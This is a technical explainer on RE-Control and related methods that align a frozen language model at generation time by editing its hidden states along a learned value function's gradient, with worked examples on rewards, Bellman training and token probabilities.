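# Steering a frozen language model's hidden states with a learned value function

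## Background: rewards, hidden states and alignment without retraining

Value-guided state editing is a way to align a language model, making its answers more helpful, less harmful or otherwise closer to what people want, without changing its weights. While the model generates an answer, a second, much smaller network takes the model's internal state as input and predicts how well the finished answer will score. At each step, the method moves that state slightly in the direction that raises the prediction, and the model continues generating from the altered state. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method as RE-Control in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*.

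### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 entries or several times as many. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and passes on a revised one. These vectors are the hidden states. Each layer also computes two further vectors for every token, a key and a value, and keeps them in memory. When a new token passes through, the layer compares it with the stored keys and mixes in the stored values according to how well their keys match. These values are unrelated to the value function. The model carries forward only the stored keys and values and the token it has just produced from the text so far.

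The last layer produces a vector $o_t$, the pre-logit state, which has 4,096 components in a typical model of seven billion parameters. A fixed matrix $W$, the output matrix, has one row per vocabulary token and turns $o_t$ into one score per token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$p(\text{token } i) = \frac{\exp\big((W o_t)_i\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((W o_t)_j\big)}$$

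With only three tokens in the vocabulary and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to all three logits changes nothing, because only differences between scores matter. The model draws a token from these probabilities, adds its keys and values to the store, and starts again. Kong and colleagues write the whole loop in one line, with $h_t$ for the stored keys and values and $y_t$ for the token drawn:

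$$y_t \sim \text{softmax}(W o_t), \qquad (h_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) = f_{\text{LM}}(h_t,\, y_t)$$

Their paper calls $o_t$ the "logit", although it comes before the output matrix. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses "pre-logit", which avoids the confusion. In the loop, an edit to $o_t$ affects later text only through the token it helps to select, while an edit to $h_t$ stays in memory and affects everything that follows.

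### Rewards from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either. A reward model turns such comparisons into numbers. It is usually a language model with its output matrix removed and a single linear layer in its place, so that it maps a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$ to one score $r(x, y)$. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in score:

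$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

If one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is two points higher, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Only differences between rewards affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. We therefore can't tell which of two sets of answers is better by comparing an average reward of 6 under one reward model with an average of −5 under another.

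The scores are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, set the pattern for this kind of training. Its labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts and agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' rankings predicted the other labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy. A method that raises the score therefore optimises for a target that is wrong fairly often, even on ordinary text.

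The standard use of a reward model is to fine-tune the language model, changing its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning method, samples responses from the model being trained, scores them, and updates the weights in small steps, with a penalty at each token for moving away from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of each preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the original model as the reference.

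Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with the fine-tuning methods PPO and DPO. Developers of leading models now do much more. The September 2026 edition of Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes training recipes that include reinforcement learning on checkable problems and, in several recent models, a final stage that merges many specialised models into one.

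### The objective and its ideal solution

PPO and DPO pursue the same goal, and most of the frozen-weight methods approximate it. They look for a distribution over responses, $\pi$, that earns a high reward without straying far from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the original model rarely gives. A large $\lambda$ keeps $\pi$ close to the original model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

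This problem has an exact solution. Take the original probability of each response, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by $\lambda$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a model can give only three responses, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and $\lambda$ is 1. The multipliers are then 1, 2.72 and 7.39.

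| Distribution | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ideal solution | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

Always giving the best response earns nearly twice the ideal solution's reward, but the divergence penalty is so large that its overall score is lower than the unaltered model's. Halving $\lambda$ to 0.5 changes the ideal solution's probabilities to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

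With three responses, computing $Z(x)$ takes a few lines of arithmetic. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses 100 tokens long, $Z(x)$ is a sum over about $10^{450}$ possible responses, which is far too many to compute. DPO avoids the sum because $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, so subtracting their scores cancels it. This helps in training, but it doesn't help with sampling a response from $\pi^*$ without changing the model's weights.

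The difficulty also remains when generating token by token. Following $\pi^*$ exactly requires multiplying the probability of each candidate token by the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ over all the ways the original model might continue after it. The right choice of token therefore depends on a reward that arrives only when the response is complete, but a learned function can predict that reward earlier.

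The tokenwise rule in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) is close to the ideal solution over whole responses, but not identical. The paper treats each token as a separate problem and proves that the best rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the exponential of $\lambda$ times its *expected* reward. (Here a larger $\lambda$ means stronger steering, the reverse of the convention above.) The ideal solution instead multiplies it by the average of the exponentials of the possible rewards, each scaled by $\lambda$. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. At $\lambda = 1$, the tokenwise rule multiplies the probability of both tokens by 2.72, while the ideal solution multiplies the first by 2.72 and the second by 4.19. Mudgal and colleagues note that their formulation is the more restrictive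 of the two.

### Approaching the ideal with frozen weights

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-$N$ for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) divides alignment methods into those that change the weights and those that use extra computation while the model generates. Fine-tuned models take little computation to run but must be trained again for each new reward. Methods that leave the weights frozen can switch rewards more easily but need extra computation for every answer.

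The simplest way to align a model without retraining is prompting, which adds instructions to the input. Best-of-N draws N complete responses from the original model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. Value-guided decoding (Mudgal et al.) uses predicted final reward to reweight candidate tokens or choose among partial responses, without changing the hidden states. Fixed steering adds the same vector to the hidden state at every token, whatever the context. State editing guided by a learned value function computes a new vector at each token from the model's current hidden state.

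All of these methods have drawbacks. According to *PromptCD* (2026), a paper on a rival decoding method, prompting is often inconsistent, edits to hidden states need separate tuning for each behaviour, and decoding methods are mostly tied to objectives fixed in advance.

Best-of-N is simple and hard to beat. In the example above, best-of-2 gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.36, 0.45 and 0.19. Its mean reward is 0.83 and its KL divergence is 0.12, so it scores 0.71 on the objective, against 0.77 for the ideal solution. Kanai and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-N asymptotically optimises the same objective, so the near-ideal score is not peculiar to this example. Best-of-N also stays close to the original model, with a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.19 for two responses and only 1.84 for sixteen.

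Best-of-N can only choose among responses that the original model generates. If good answers make up 1% of what the model produces, sixteen samples include a good one only 15% of the time. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) treats this as the basic limit of all methods that sample and select. This limit is the main argument for steering the model during generation instead.

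*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that edits to the pre-logit state cannot in general reproduce the ideal solution. This is partly due to the size of the output matrix. A vector with 4,096 components can shift 32,000 logits only in certain combinations, so an edit will usually raise the logits of some unintended tokens.

### From a classifier's gradient to a value function

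The idea of steering a frozen model with gradients on its internal state predates ChatGPT. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used it to control the topic and sentiment of text from the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. A small attribute model, either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier, estimated the probability that the text had the desired attribute. At each token, they computed the gradient of the log of that probability with respect to the stored keys and values, and moved the keys and values along it, typically three to ten times. They then ran the model forward again with the altered keys and values and sampled the next token. Because these updates alone soon produced unrealistic text, they added a KL term to the update and blended the altered token probabilities with the original ones.

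One experiment compared editing the model's hidden states with reranking, in which the unedited model writes several samples and the attribute model picks one. Human annotators judged the results and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 unaltered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
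| Editing only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Editing and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Editing hidden states controlled topic much better than reranking did. For sentiment, reranking alone did slightly better and kept the text fluent, while editing alone lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. According to Dathathri and colleagues, the results differ because unsteered GPT-2 often writes negative sentences, for example, so a handful of samples will usually include one, but it rarely writes about a given topic by chance. Combining the two methods worked best on both tasks.

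The same method, used with a toxicity classifier, cut the rate of toxic output from 63.6% to 4.6% on prompts designed to provoke it. On three ordinary prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, the rate fell on two, from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%, but rose on the third, from 8% to 10%.

A classifier can judge the topic or sentiment of half a paragraph, but helpfulness is harder to judge part-way through, because an answer that opens well may end badly and a reward model trained on complete responses gives no reliable score before the end. Kong and colleagues credit Plug and Play Language Models as the origin of this kind of hidden-state editing. They kept its notation almost unchanged but replaced the classifier with a value function, which is a network that predicts the finished response's reward from the state part-way through. In their experiments they edited only the pre-logit state,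 so each gradient passes through a value network of two or three layers, whereas Dathathri and colleagues had to send it back through the transformer itself.

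## The value function: predicting the final reward from a hidden state

Kong and colleagues took the definition and training procedure for RE-Control's value function from control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, such as robots and vehicles.

### The language model as a system to steer

Control theory describes a system by its state $s_t$ at time $t$. The next state depends on the current one, on a control input $u_t$ and on random noise $\omega_t$:

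$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\, u_t,\, \omega_t)$$

For a robot arm, the state might be the position and speed of each joint, the control input might be the force from each motor, and the noise might be any small, unpredictable disturbance.

For a language model, Kong and colleagues define the state as the stored keys and values $h_t$ together with the pre-logit state $o_t$. The sampled token $y_t$ takes the place of the noise. The prompt sets the initial state $s_0$, and the process ends when the model produces its stop token, EOS. An ordinary language model has no control input, so the method adds a control signal to each part of the state:

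$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t + u_t^o, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t + u_t^h$$

The model samples $y_t$ using $\tilde{o}_t$ in place of $o_t$, then computes the next state from $\tilde{h}_t$ and $y_t$. Either signal can be zero, and the RE-Control experiments used only $u_t^o$.

RE-Control treats the token as noise, whereas reinforcement learning research usually treats it as the action. In *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on estimating values when training language models, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only change between states is the added token. Both descriptions give an unfinished response the same value under the unsteered model, but they differ in what the method can choose. RE-Control chooses a vector, and the token is still drawn at random. In the robot example, the motors don't affect the disturbances, but here the control signal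 changes the odds of the draw.

The reward is zero at every token except the last:

$$R([x, y_{\le t}]) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y_t \neq \text{EOS} \\ r([x, y_{\le t}]) & \text{if } y_t = \text{EOS} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ can come from a reward model or from a simple rule. Kong and colleagues give the example of a reward of 1 for a summary of fewer than ten words and 0 for a longer one. The goal is to find the control signals that maximise the expected reward minus a penalty on their size:

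$$\max_{u_1, \dots, u_T} \;\; \mathbb{E}[R] \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert u_t \rVert_2^2$$

This penalty serves the same purpose as the KL divergence in PPO and DPO, but it measures how far the hidden state moves rather than how much the token probabilities change.

### The value of an unfinished response

The value $V(s_t)$ is the average final reward over all the ways the unsteered model might continue from $s_t$. One way to estimate it is to generate, say, twenty continuations, score them all and take the mean, but doing that at every token would be far too slow. The Bellman equation, a standard tool of control theory and reinforcement learning, relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

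$$V(s_t) = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\,[V(s_{t+1})] & \text{if } y_t \neq \text{EOS} \\ r([x, y_{\le t}]) & \text{if } y_t = \text{EOS} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the model is about to write either "Sure", with probability 0.75, or "Sorry", with probability 0.25. If the state after "Sure" has a value of 2 and the state after "Sorry" has a value of 6, the current state has a value of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. If the model might also stop here, the average also includes the reward for stopping, weighted by the probability of the stop token.

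The equation doesn't discount future rewards, so a reward a hundred tokens later counts in full. This also means that the value stays the same on average while the unsteered model writes. Individual tokens raise or lower it, but these changes average out to zero. Mudgal and colleagues describe this as the original model having zero advantage over itself. Steering aims to make the value rise on average.

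### Training step by step

Kong and colleagues took their training prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of 161,000 training comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, and SHP, a Stanford dataset of 349,000 training comparisons between Reddit comments. The unsteered model writes one response to each prompt, and a reward model scores it. The reward model was a seven-billion-parameter network for HH-RLHF and the thirteen-billion-parameter UltraRM for SHP. They had first used a different reward model during peer review but dropped it after finding it unreliable, since the value function learns to reproduce the reward model's errors.

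The method also stores the pre-logit state at every token of every response. The value function is a feed-forward network that takes in one of these states and outputs one number. It had three layers for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF and two in the other experiments, all with a width of 4,096. A three-layer network of this size has about 34 million weights, about 0.5% as many as the language model. Training used the Adam optimiser and ran for 100 passes over the data.

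For each state, the training loss is the squared difference between the network's prediction $V_\phi(s_t)$ and a target $v_t$:

$$L = \sum_{i} \sum_{t} \big(V_\phi(s_t^i) - v_t^i\big)^2, \qquad v_t^i = \begin{cases} V_\phi(s_{t+1}^i) & \text{if } y_t^i \neq \text{EOS} \\ r^i & \text{if } y_t^i = \text{EOS} \end{cases}$$

where $i$ runs over the prompts. Only the last state of each response has the reward as its target. Every other state has the network's own prediction for the following state. Using a prediction as a target in this way is called bootstrapping.

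For example, a response might have three tokens, "Of", "course" and the stop token, and a reward of 4. The states before these tokens are $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$, in order. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the method keeps a separate number for each state, that all three numbers start at zero, and that each pass moves every number halfway to its target.

| Passes completed | $V(s_0)$ | $V(s_1)$ | $V(s_2)$ |
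|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.96 | 4.00 |

On the first pass, only $s_2$ has a nonzero target. On the second, the target for $s_1$ is the new prediction $V(s_2) = 2$, so $V(s_1)$ moves to 1. The reward first affects $V(s_0)$ on the third pass. The loss is 16 before the first pass, 8 before the second, and 6 before the third.

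The target stays fixed during each update, which is the "stop-gradient" in the paper's version of the loss. Without it, training could also shrink the error by moving the target towards the prediction. Before the second pass, for example, $V(s_1)$ is 0 and $V(s_2)$ is 2, so training would pull $V(s_2)$ down as well as $V(s_1)$ up, although only $V(s_2)$ contains any information about the reward.

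If one in four of the model's continuations after "Of" ends with a reward of 0 and the rest end with 4, the correct value of $s_1$ is the average, 3. But with one response per prompt, the training data almost never contain two continuations of the same state. The value function therefore has to average over similar states in responses to other prompts, which requires a network because a lookup table can't generalize between states. With a maximum of 128 tokens per response, HH-RLHF yields up to about 20 million stored states but only about 160,000 rewards.

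A lookup table would also be too slow. The reward moves back one token per pass, so 100 passes would not bring it to the start of a 128-token response. The reward can spread faster in a network, which uses the same weights for every state, so raising its prediction for late states also changes its predictions for similar early ones. The length limit is another complication, because Kong and colleagues define their target only for responses that end with the stop token, and some of the responses they print break off in mid-sentence. Chen and colleagues count a response as ended when it either produces the stop token or reaches the maximum length.

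### Other ways to set the target

A value function can also be trained without bootstrapping. Mudgal and colleagues compare two ways of training one for Controlled Decoding, their method of reweighting tokens. One, CD-FUDGE, uses the final reward as the target for every state in the response, so all three states in the example above would have a target of 4 from the first pass. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, this training converges to a stationary point of the loss they would ideally minimise, the squared distance from the true values, as long as the original model wrote the responses. The disadvantage is that the targets are noisy, because when a response starts well but happens to end badly, even its early states have a low target.

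Their other version, CD-Q, bootstraps from the average of its own predictions over all possible next tokens, weighted by the original model's probabilities. This averages out the randomness of sampling each token. Because the probabilities in the target come from the original model, CD-Q can also train on responses that another model or a person wrote. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, CD-FUDGE's predictions for finished responses were much noisier than CD-Q's.

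RE-Control bootstraps as CD-Q does, but only from the token that the model sampled. Averaging over all next tokens would be impractical. The value function takes a hidden state as input, so finding the value of each candidate token would require running the language model once per candidate, or 32,000 times for every position in every training response. CD-Q avoids this because its scorer is a language model that returns a value for every token in the vocabulary at once.

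Bootstrapping with a neural network is also not guaranteed, in general, to converge to the right values. Mudgal and colleagues note that a simple modification of CD-Q provably converges, and Kong and colleagues list provably convergent algorithms as a possible improvement to RE-Control.

### Reward models, token values and prefix scorers

Several functions in this literature put out an estimate of the same reward, and the differences between them decide what a method can do.

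| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and complete response, as text | Score of that response |
| RE-Control's value function | Hidden state part-way through a response | Expected final reward |
| Q-function | State and a candidate next token | Expected final reward if the model writes that token |
| Controlled Decoding's prefix scorer | Prompt and partial response, as text | Expected final reward for each possible next token |

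In reinforcement learning, a Q-function gives the value of taking an action in a given state. Here the action is writing a token $z$, which always leads to the same next state, so $Q(s_t, z)$ equals the value of that next state. A method with one value per candidate token can raise or lower each candidate's probability directly. RE-Control needs the gradient of a value function of the hidden state, which gives the direction in which to move that state. A list of values for separate tokens doesn't provide this gradient.

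Like RE-Control's value function, the prefix scorer in Controlled Decoding estimates the expected reward under the original model. But it is a complete language model, fine-tuned from the small PaLM 2-XXS, so it takes more compute to run. Because its input is text, it can also work with other language models. Mudgal and colleagues used scorers trained with PaLM 2-XXS on two larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, and they performed about as well as best-of-N. RE-Control's value function takes in the hidden states of one particular model and doesn't work on another model's, so each language model needs its own.

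Kong and colleagues compared RE-Control with a baseline they call "CD prefix", which uses RE-Control's own value function to score candidate tokens. Mudgal and colleagues had trained a separate language model to do this in Controlled Decoding. The comparison therefore tests two uses of the same value function, editing the hidden state and reweighting tokens, and doesn't test Controlled Decoding with its original scorer.

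### One-step policy iteration

In control theory, a policy is a rule for choosing the control input in each state. To find a good policy, policy iteration first computes the value function of the current policy, then changes the policy so that in each state it picks the control input that leads to the highest value. The new policy has a different value function, so policy iteration repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

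RE-Control performs one round of policy iteration. It first trains a value function to predict rewards for the unsteered model, where the policy is to add no control signal. It then improves on that policy by using the value function to edit hidden states during generation. It doesn't train a new value function for the steered model.

As a result, the value function is out of date as soon as steering begins. It predicts the reward the model would get if it wrote the rest of the response without steering, but the method will steer every later token too. Suppose the model can write token A or token B. After A, the unsteered model ends with a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so A has a value of 1. After B, it ends with a reward of 4 one time in five and 0 otherwise, so B has a value of 0.8. Now suppose that later steering multiplies the odds of the better ending by four. The chance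 of the better ending rises to 80% after A and 50% after B, so the expected rewards become 1.6 and 2, and B is the better choice even though the value function still ranks A higher.

Kong and colleagues say they stop after a single round to avoid moving too far from the original model. An out-of-date value function is still safe to use if it is accurate. If every edit makes the expected value of the next state at least as high as the current value, the expected final reward can't be lower than without steering, though steering may miss the best option, as in the example. The tokenwise rule of Mudgal and colleagues, which is optimal for a single token, also uses values under the original model. Stopping after one round means that one value function works for every strength of steering. A second round would require generating and scoring another 160,000 or so responses with steering switched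 on, and the new values would be correct only for the strength used to generate them.

The stated reason is weaker than it looks, though, because the size and number of the edits determine how far the model moves, and a second round of training could keep both small. More accurate values might allow smaller edits for the same reward. The guarantee against harm applies only to exact values, and steering takes the model into states that were rare or absent in the training data, where the network's predictions are least reliable. Kong and colleagues suggest testing whether more rounds would help.

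Another remedy is to train the value function to predict the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ instead of $r$, as in the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective. With $\lambda = 1$, the averages in the example are 4.2 for A and 11.7 for B, so this value function would favour B. It would take later steering into account without sampling from a steered model, but it would be correct for only one value of $\lambda$, and a few very high rewards would dominate its training.

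### Predicting from the pre-logit state alone

RE-Control defines the state to include the stored keys and values, but the value function that Kong and colleagues trained takes only $o_t$ as input. In their June 2024 preprint, they present this as a convenience. In the published version, they add that policy iteration strictly requires the value function to take in the full state, even when the method edits only part of it, but that $o_t$ alone was enough for good results in practice.

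In a seven-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, the full state contains 262,144 numbers for every token of the prompt and response, whereas $o_t$ has 4,096 in total. Kong and colleagues describe one way to reduce the keys and values to a fixed size, but leave it for later work. The network would multiply each stored key by a learned vector to get a weight, average the stored values using these weights, and take the average as input alongside $o_t$.

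The pre-logit state contains information about the earlier text, because every layer before it mixes in the stored values, but the model uses it to determine the next token. Unless the output matrix is unusual, one can recover $o_t$ from the full list of logits, so the two hold the same information. The value function is in effect predicting the final reward from the scores for the next token. These scores still carry information about the context, since the scores of thousands of unlikely tokens also vary with it. But two very different responses can have almost the same state at a point where both are about to write "the".

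Suppose one of these responses is a polite refusal that earns a reward of 6 and the other is a set of harmful instructions that earns 2. If they pass through nearly the same pre-logit state and are equally common, the best prediction at that point is 4 for both. Bootstrapping passes this error back to the states just before that point, giving them a target of 4 even if their own pre-logit states are easy to tell apart. Training on the final reward directly, as CD-FUDGE does, would give those earlier states the correct targets of 6 and 2. The Bellman equation is exact only for the full state, so leaving out the keys and values weakens the case for bootstrapping.

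RE-Control's edits affect the response only by changing the odds of the next token. To judge whether the new odds are better, an exact value function would have to account for how the response would continue after each token, which depends on the keys and values. RE-Control's network doesn't take these as input, so it has to rely on correlations in its training data, such as a tendency for responses to get higher rewards when "Sorry" has a high score.

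### How accurate the predictions are

Kong and colleagues judge the value function by the quality of the steered text, not by comparing its predictions with sampled outcomes. Tests of similar functions have given mixed results.

Mudgal and colleagues used 1,500 pairs from HH-RLHF to check whether their scorers gave the higher value to the response that people had preferred. On the test set, where guessing would score 50%, the reward model was right 70.9% of the time, CD-FUDGE 62.9% and CD-Q 63.1%. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data and call good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient. The responses were complete, and unfinished ones are presumably harder to score because the scorer must predict how they will continue.

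Chen and colleagues tested how well critics, the value functions that PPO trains alongside the language model, predict the final reward part-way through a response. They froze a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained a critic starting from the same model. They then compared the critic's predictions at about 5,000 points in solutions to maths problems with the average outcome of twenty new continuations from each point. As a baseline, they gave every point in a solution the average reward of forty responses to the same problem, ignoring what the model had written so far. The baseline's average error was 0.164, while the critic's was 0.161 on responses it had not trained on and 0.152 on those it had. On science questions, the baseline's error was 0.215, while the critic's was 0.220 on responses it had not trained on and 0.198 on those it had. Most of the critic's predictions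 were close to the baseline's, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the critics had collapsed to predicting roughly one value per problem.

If the same happened to RE-Control's value function, its gradient would point towards states typical of prompts that earn high rewards, and would provide little information about how to answer the current prompt. The result doesn't transfer directly, because those critics learned from maths and science problems instead of human preferences, and read text instead of stored hidden states. The measurement is also rough. With right-or-wrong answers and only twenty continuations, even a perfect predictor would show an average error of up to about 0.09. Still, the critic did slightly worse when its targets included some bootstrapping (an error of 0.169 on new responses) than when they were simply the final reward, which is relevant because RE-Control bootstraps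 fully.

Hidden states seem to contain useful information. Chen and colleagues' method, Hista, estimates the value of a state by averaging the rewards of other responses, giving more weight to those with similar hidden states. It was more accurate than the baseline in every subject they tested. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* also estimates values from a model's own hidden states during reinforcement learning on maths problems, and its estimator performed about as well as a separate value model the size of a language model. That supports using hidden states as input, but matching a large value model is not a demanding standard if such models often do no better than a single average per prompt.

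### Training on preferences as well as rewards

*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) keeps RE-Control's network and edits but trains the value function differently. The HH-RLHF and SHP datasets contain pairs of responses, one of which people preferred, but RE-Control's training uses only their prompts, so the pairs affect its value function only through the reward model. Pref-CTRL adds two losses that use the pairs directly.

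To compute these losses, the frozen language model processes the preferred and the rejected response from the dataset, and the method takes the final pre-logit state of each, $s^{\text{pref}}$ and $s^{\text{rej}}$. The margin loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V_\phi(s^{\text{pref}}) - V_\phi(s^{\text{rej}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss that reward models train on. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response's value is one point higher than the rejected one's, and 1.31 if it is one point lower. It trains the value function to rank responses as people do, whereas RE-Control's loss only trains each prediction to be numerically close to its target. People or other models wrote these responses, but that doesn't matter at the final state, where nothing remains to be written and the value doesn't depend on which model would continue.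 Steering mostly happens earlier in the response, where this loss can help only through the weights that all states share.

The margin loss never reaches zero. At a gap of three points it is still 0.05, so training keeps pushing the values apart. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest that this can lead to over-optimisation, and add a second loss, the regulariser, to prevent it:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big(V_\phi(s_N) - V_\phi(s^{\text{pref}})\big)^2$$

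Here $s_N$ is the final state of the language model's own response. The complete loss is the unweighted sum of RE-Control's loss, the margin loss and the regulariser. RE-Control's loss pulls the value of the model's own response towards its reward, and the regulariser pulls the value of the preferred response towards the value of the model's own response. This limits how far the preferred response's value can rise, so the gap between the preferred and rejected responses has to widen mainly through a fall in the rejected response's value.

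Ashrafi and colleagues also intend the regulariser to keep the text fluent. It can only do this indirectly, because it contains no measure of fluency and doesn't limit the size of the edits. Another drawback is that when the preferred response is better than the model's own, the regulariser still pushes the two responses' values together, which contradicts the reward model's scores.

In Ashrafi and colleagues' experiments, the regulariser alone brought no improvement, and the margin loss alone gave lower win rates than RE-Control in several comparisons. Together they slightly outperformed RE-Control in most comparisons. Training Pref-CTRL requires preference pairs for each goal, whereas RE-Control can be trained with any rule that assigns a number to a finished response. Pref-CTRL's value function still takes only the pre-logit state as input, and Ashrafi and colleagues leave an attention-based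 version to future work.

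## The control signal: how a gradient step changes the next token

The value function returns a number for any vector of the right size, including vectors the language model would never produce. RE-Control relies on this when it moves the pre-logit state along the function's gradient several times before sampling each token.

### The update rule

The gradient of the value function, $\nabla V$, is a vector with one slope for each component of the state. If the slope for a component is −0.5, increasing that component by 0.1 lowers the predicted reward by about 0.05. Of all small moves of a given length, a move along the gradient raises the prediction most. For each token, the procedure of Kong and colleagues is:

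1. Run the language model on the text so far and take the pre-logit state $o$.
2. Set the control signal $u$ to zero.
3. Compute the gradient of $V$ at $o + u$ and replace $u$ with $u + \alpha \nabla V(o + u)$.
4. Repeat step 3 until it has run $n$ times.
5. Draw the next token from $\text{softmax}(W(o + u))$, add it to the text, and return to step 1.

The only settings are the step size $\alpha$ and the number of updates $n$, which Kong and colleagues chose separately for each model and dataset. Falcon-7B and Llama-3-8B are open models about the same size as Vicuna-7B.

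| Model and dataset | Step size $\alpha$ | Updates $n$ | $\alpha \times n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.5 | 30 | 15 |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 0.2 | 200 | 40 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 1.0 | 30 | 30 |

If the gradient stayed constant, the final $u$ would equal the gradient times the number in the last column. These numbers don't show which model had the largest edits, because the gradients of separately trained value functions can differ in length.

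Kong and colleagues set aside 1,000 training prompts and chose the settings with the highest sum of average reward, diversity (how rarely the text repeats itself) and coherence (how close the response is in meaning to the prompt). The objective includes a penalty on the size of $u$, but the update does not. Instead, a small step size and a limited number of updates limit the size of $u$.

### Why the direction depends on the context

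Ashrafi and colleagues, who copied RE-Control's value network for Pref-CTRL, describe its layers. Each layer except the last multiplies its input by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. With one hidden layer, the network and its gradient are

$$V(o) = a^\top \max(0,\, Bo + c) + d, \qquad \nabla V(o) = B^\top \big(a \odot m(o)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors component by component, and $m(o)$ has a 1 for each hidden unit with a positive input and a 0 for the rest. The gradient is therefore a weighted sum of rows of $B$, and the state affects it only by determining which rows enter the sum. Two states that activate the same units get exactly the same direction.

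A linear value function, $V(o) = w^\top o + d$, has the gradient $w$ at every state, so thirty updates of size 0.5 would add the same steering vector, $15w$, to every pre-logit state. Kong and colleagues used almost exactly this as a baseline. They fitted a linear regression to predict the reward from the state at the end of the prompt, and added a multiple of its weights to the state at every token. RE-Control differs in that its value function has ReLU units and is trained on states from the whole response.

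### From the control signal to token probabilities

The output matrix is linear, so an edit to the pre-logit state adds a fixed amount to each logit:

$$W(o + u) = Wo + Wu$$

Putting this into the softmax gives the new probability $p'_i$ of token $i$ in terms of the old one:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i\, \exp\big((Wu)_i\big)}{\sum_j p_j\, \exp\big((Wu)_j\big)}$$

The edit multiplies each token's probability by $\exp((Wu)_i)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The shift $(Wu)_i$ is the dot product of $u$ with the token's row in $W$, so the edit favours tokens whose rows point in a similar direction to $u$.

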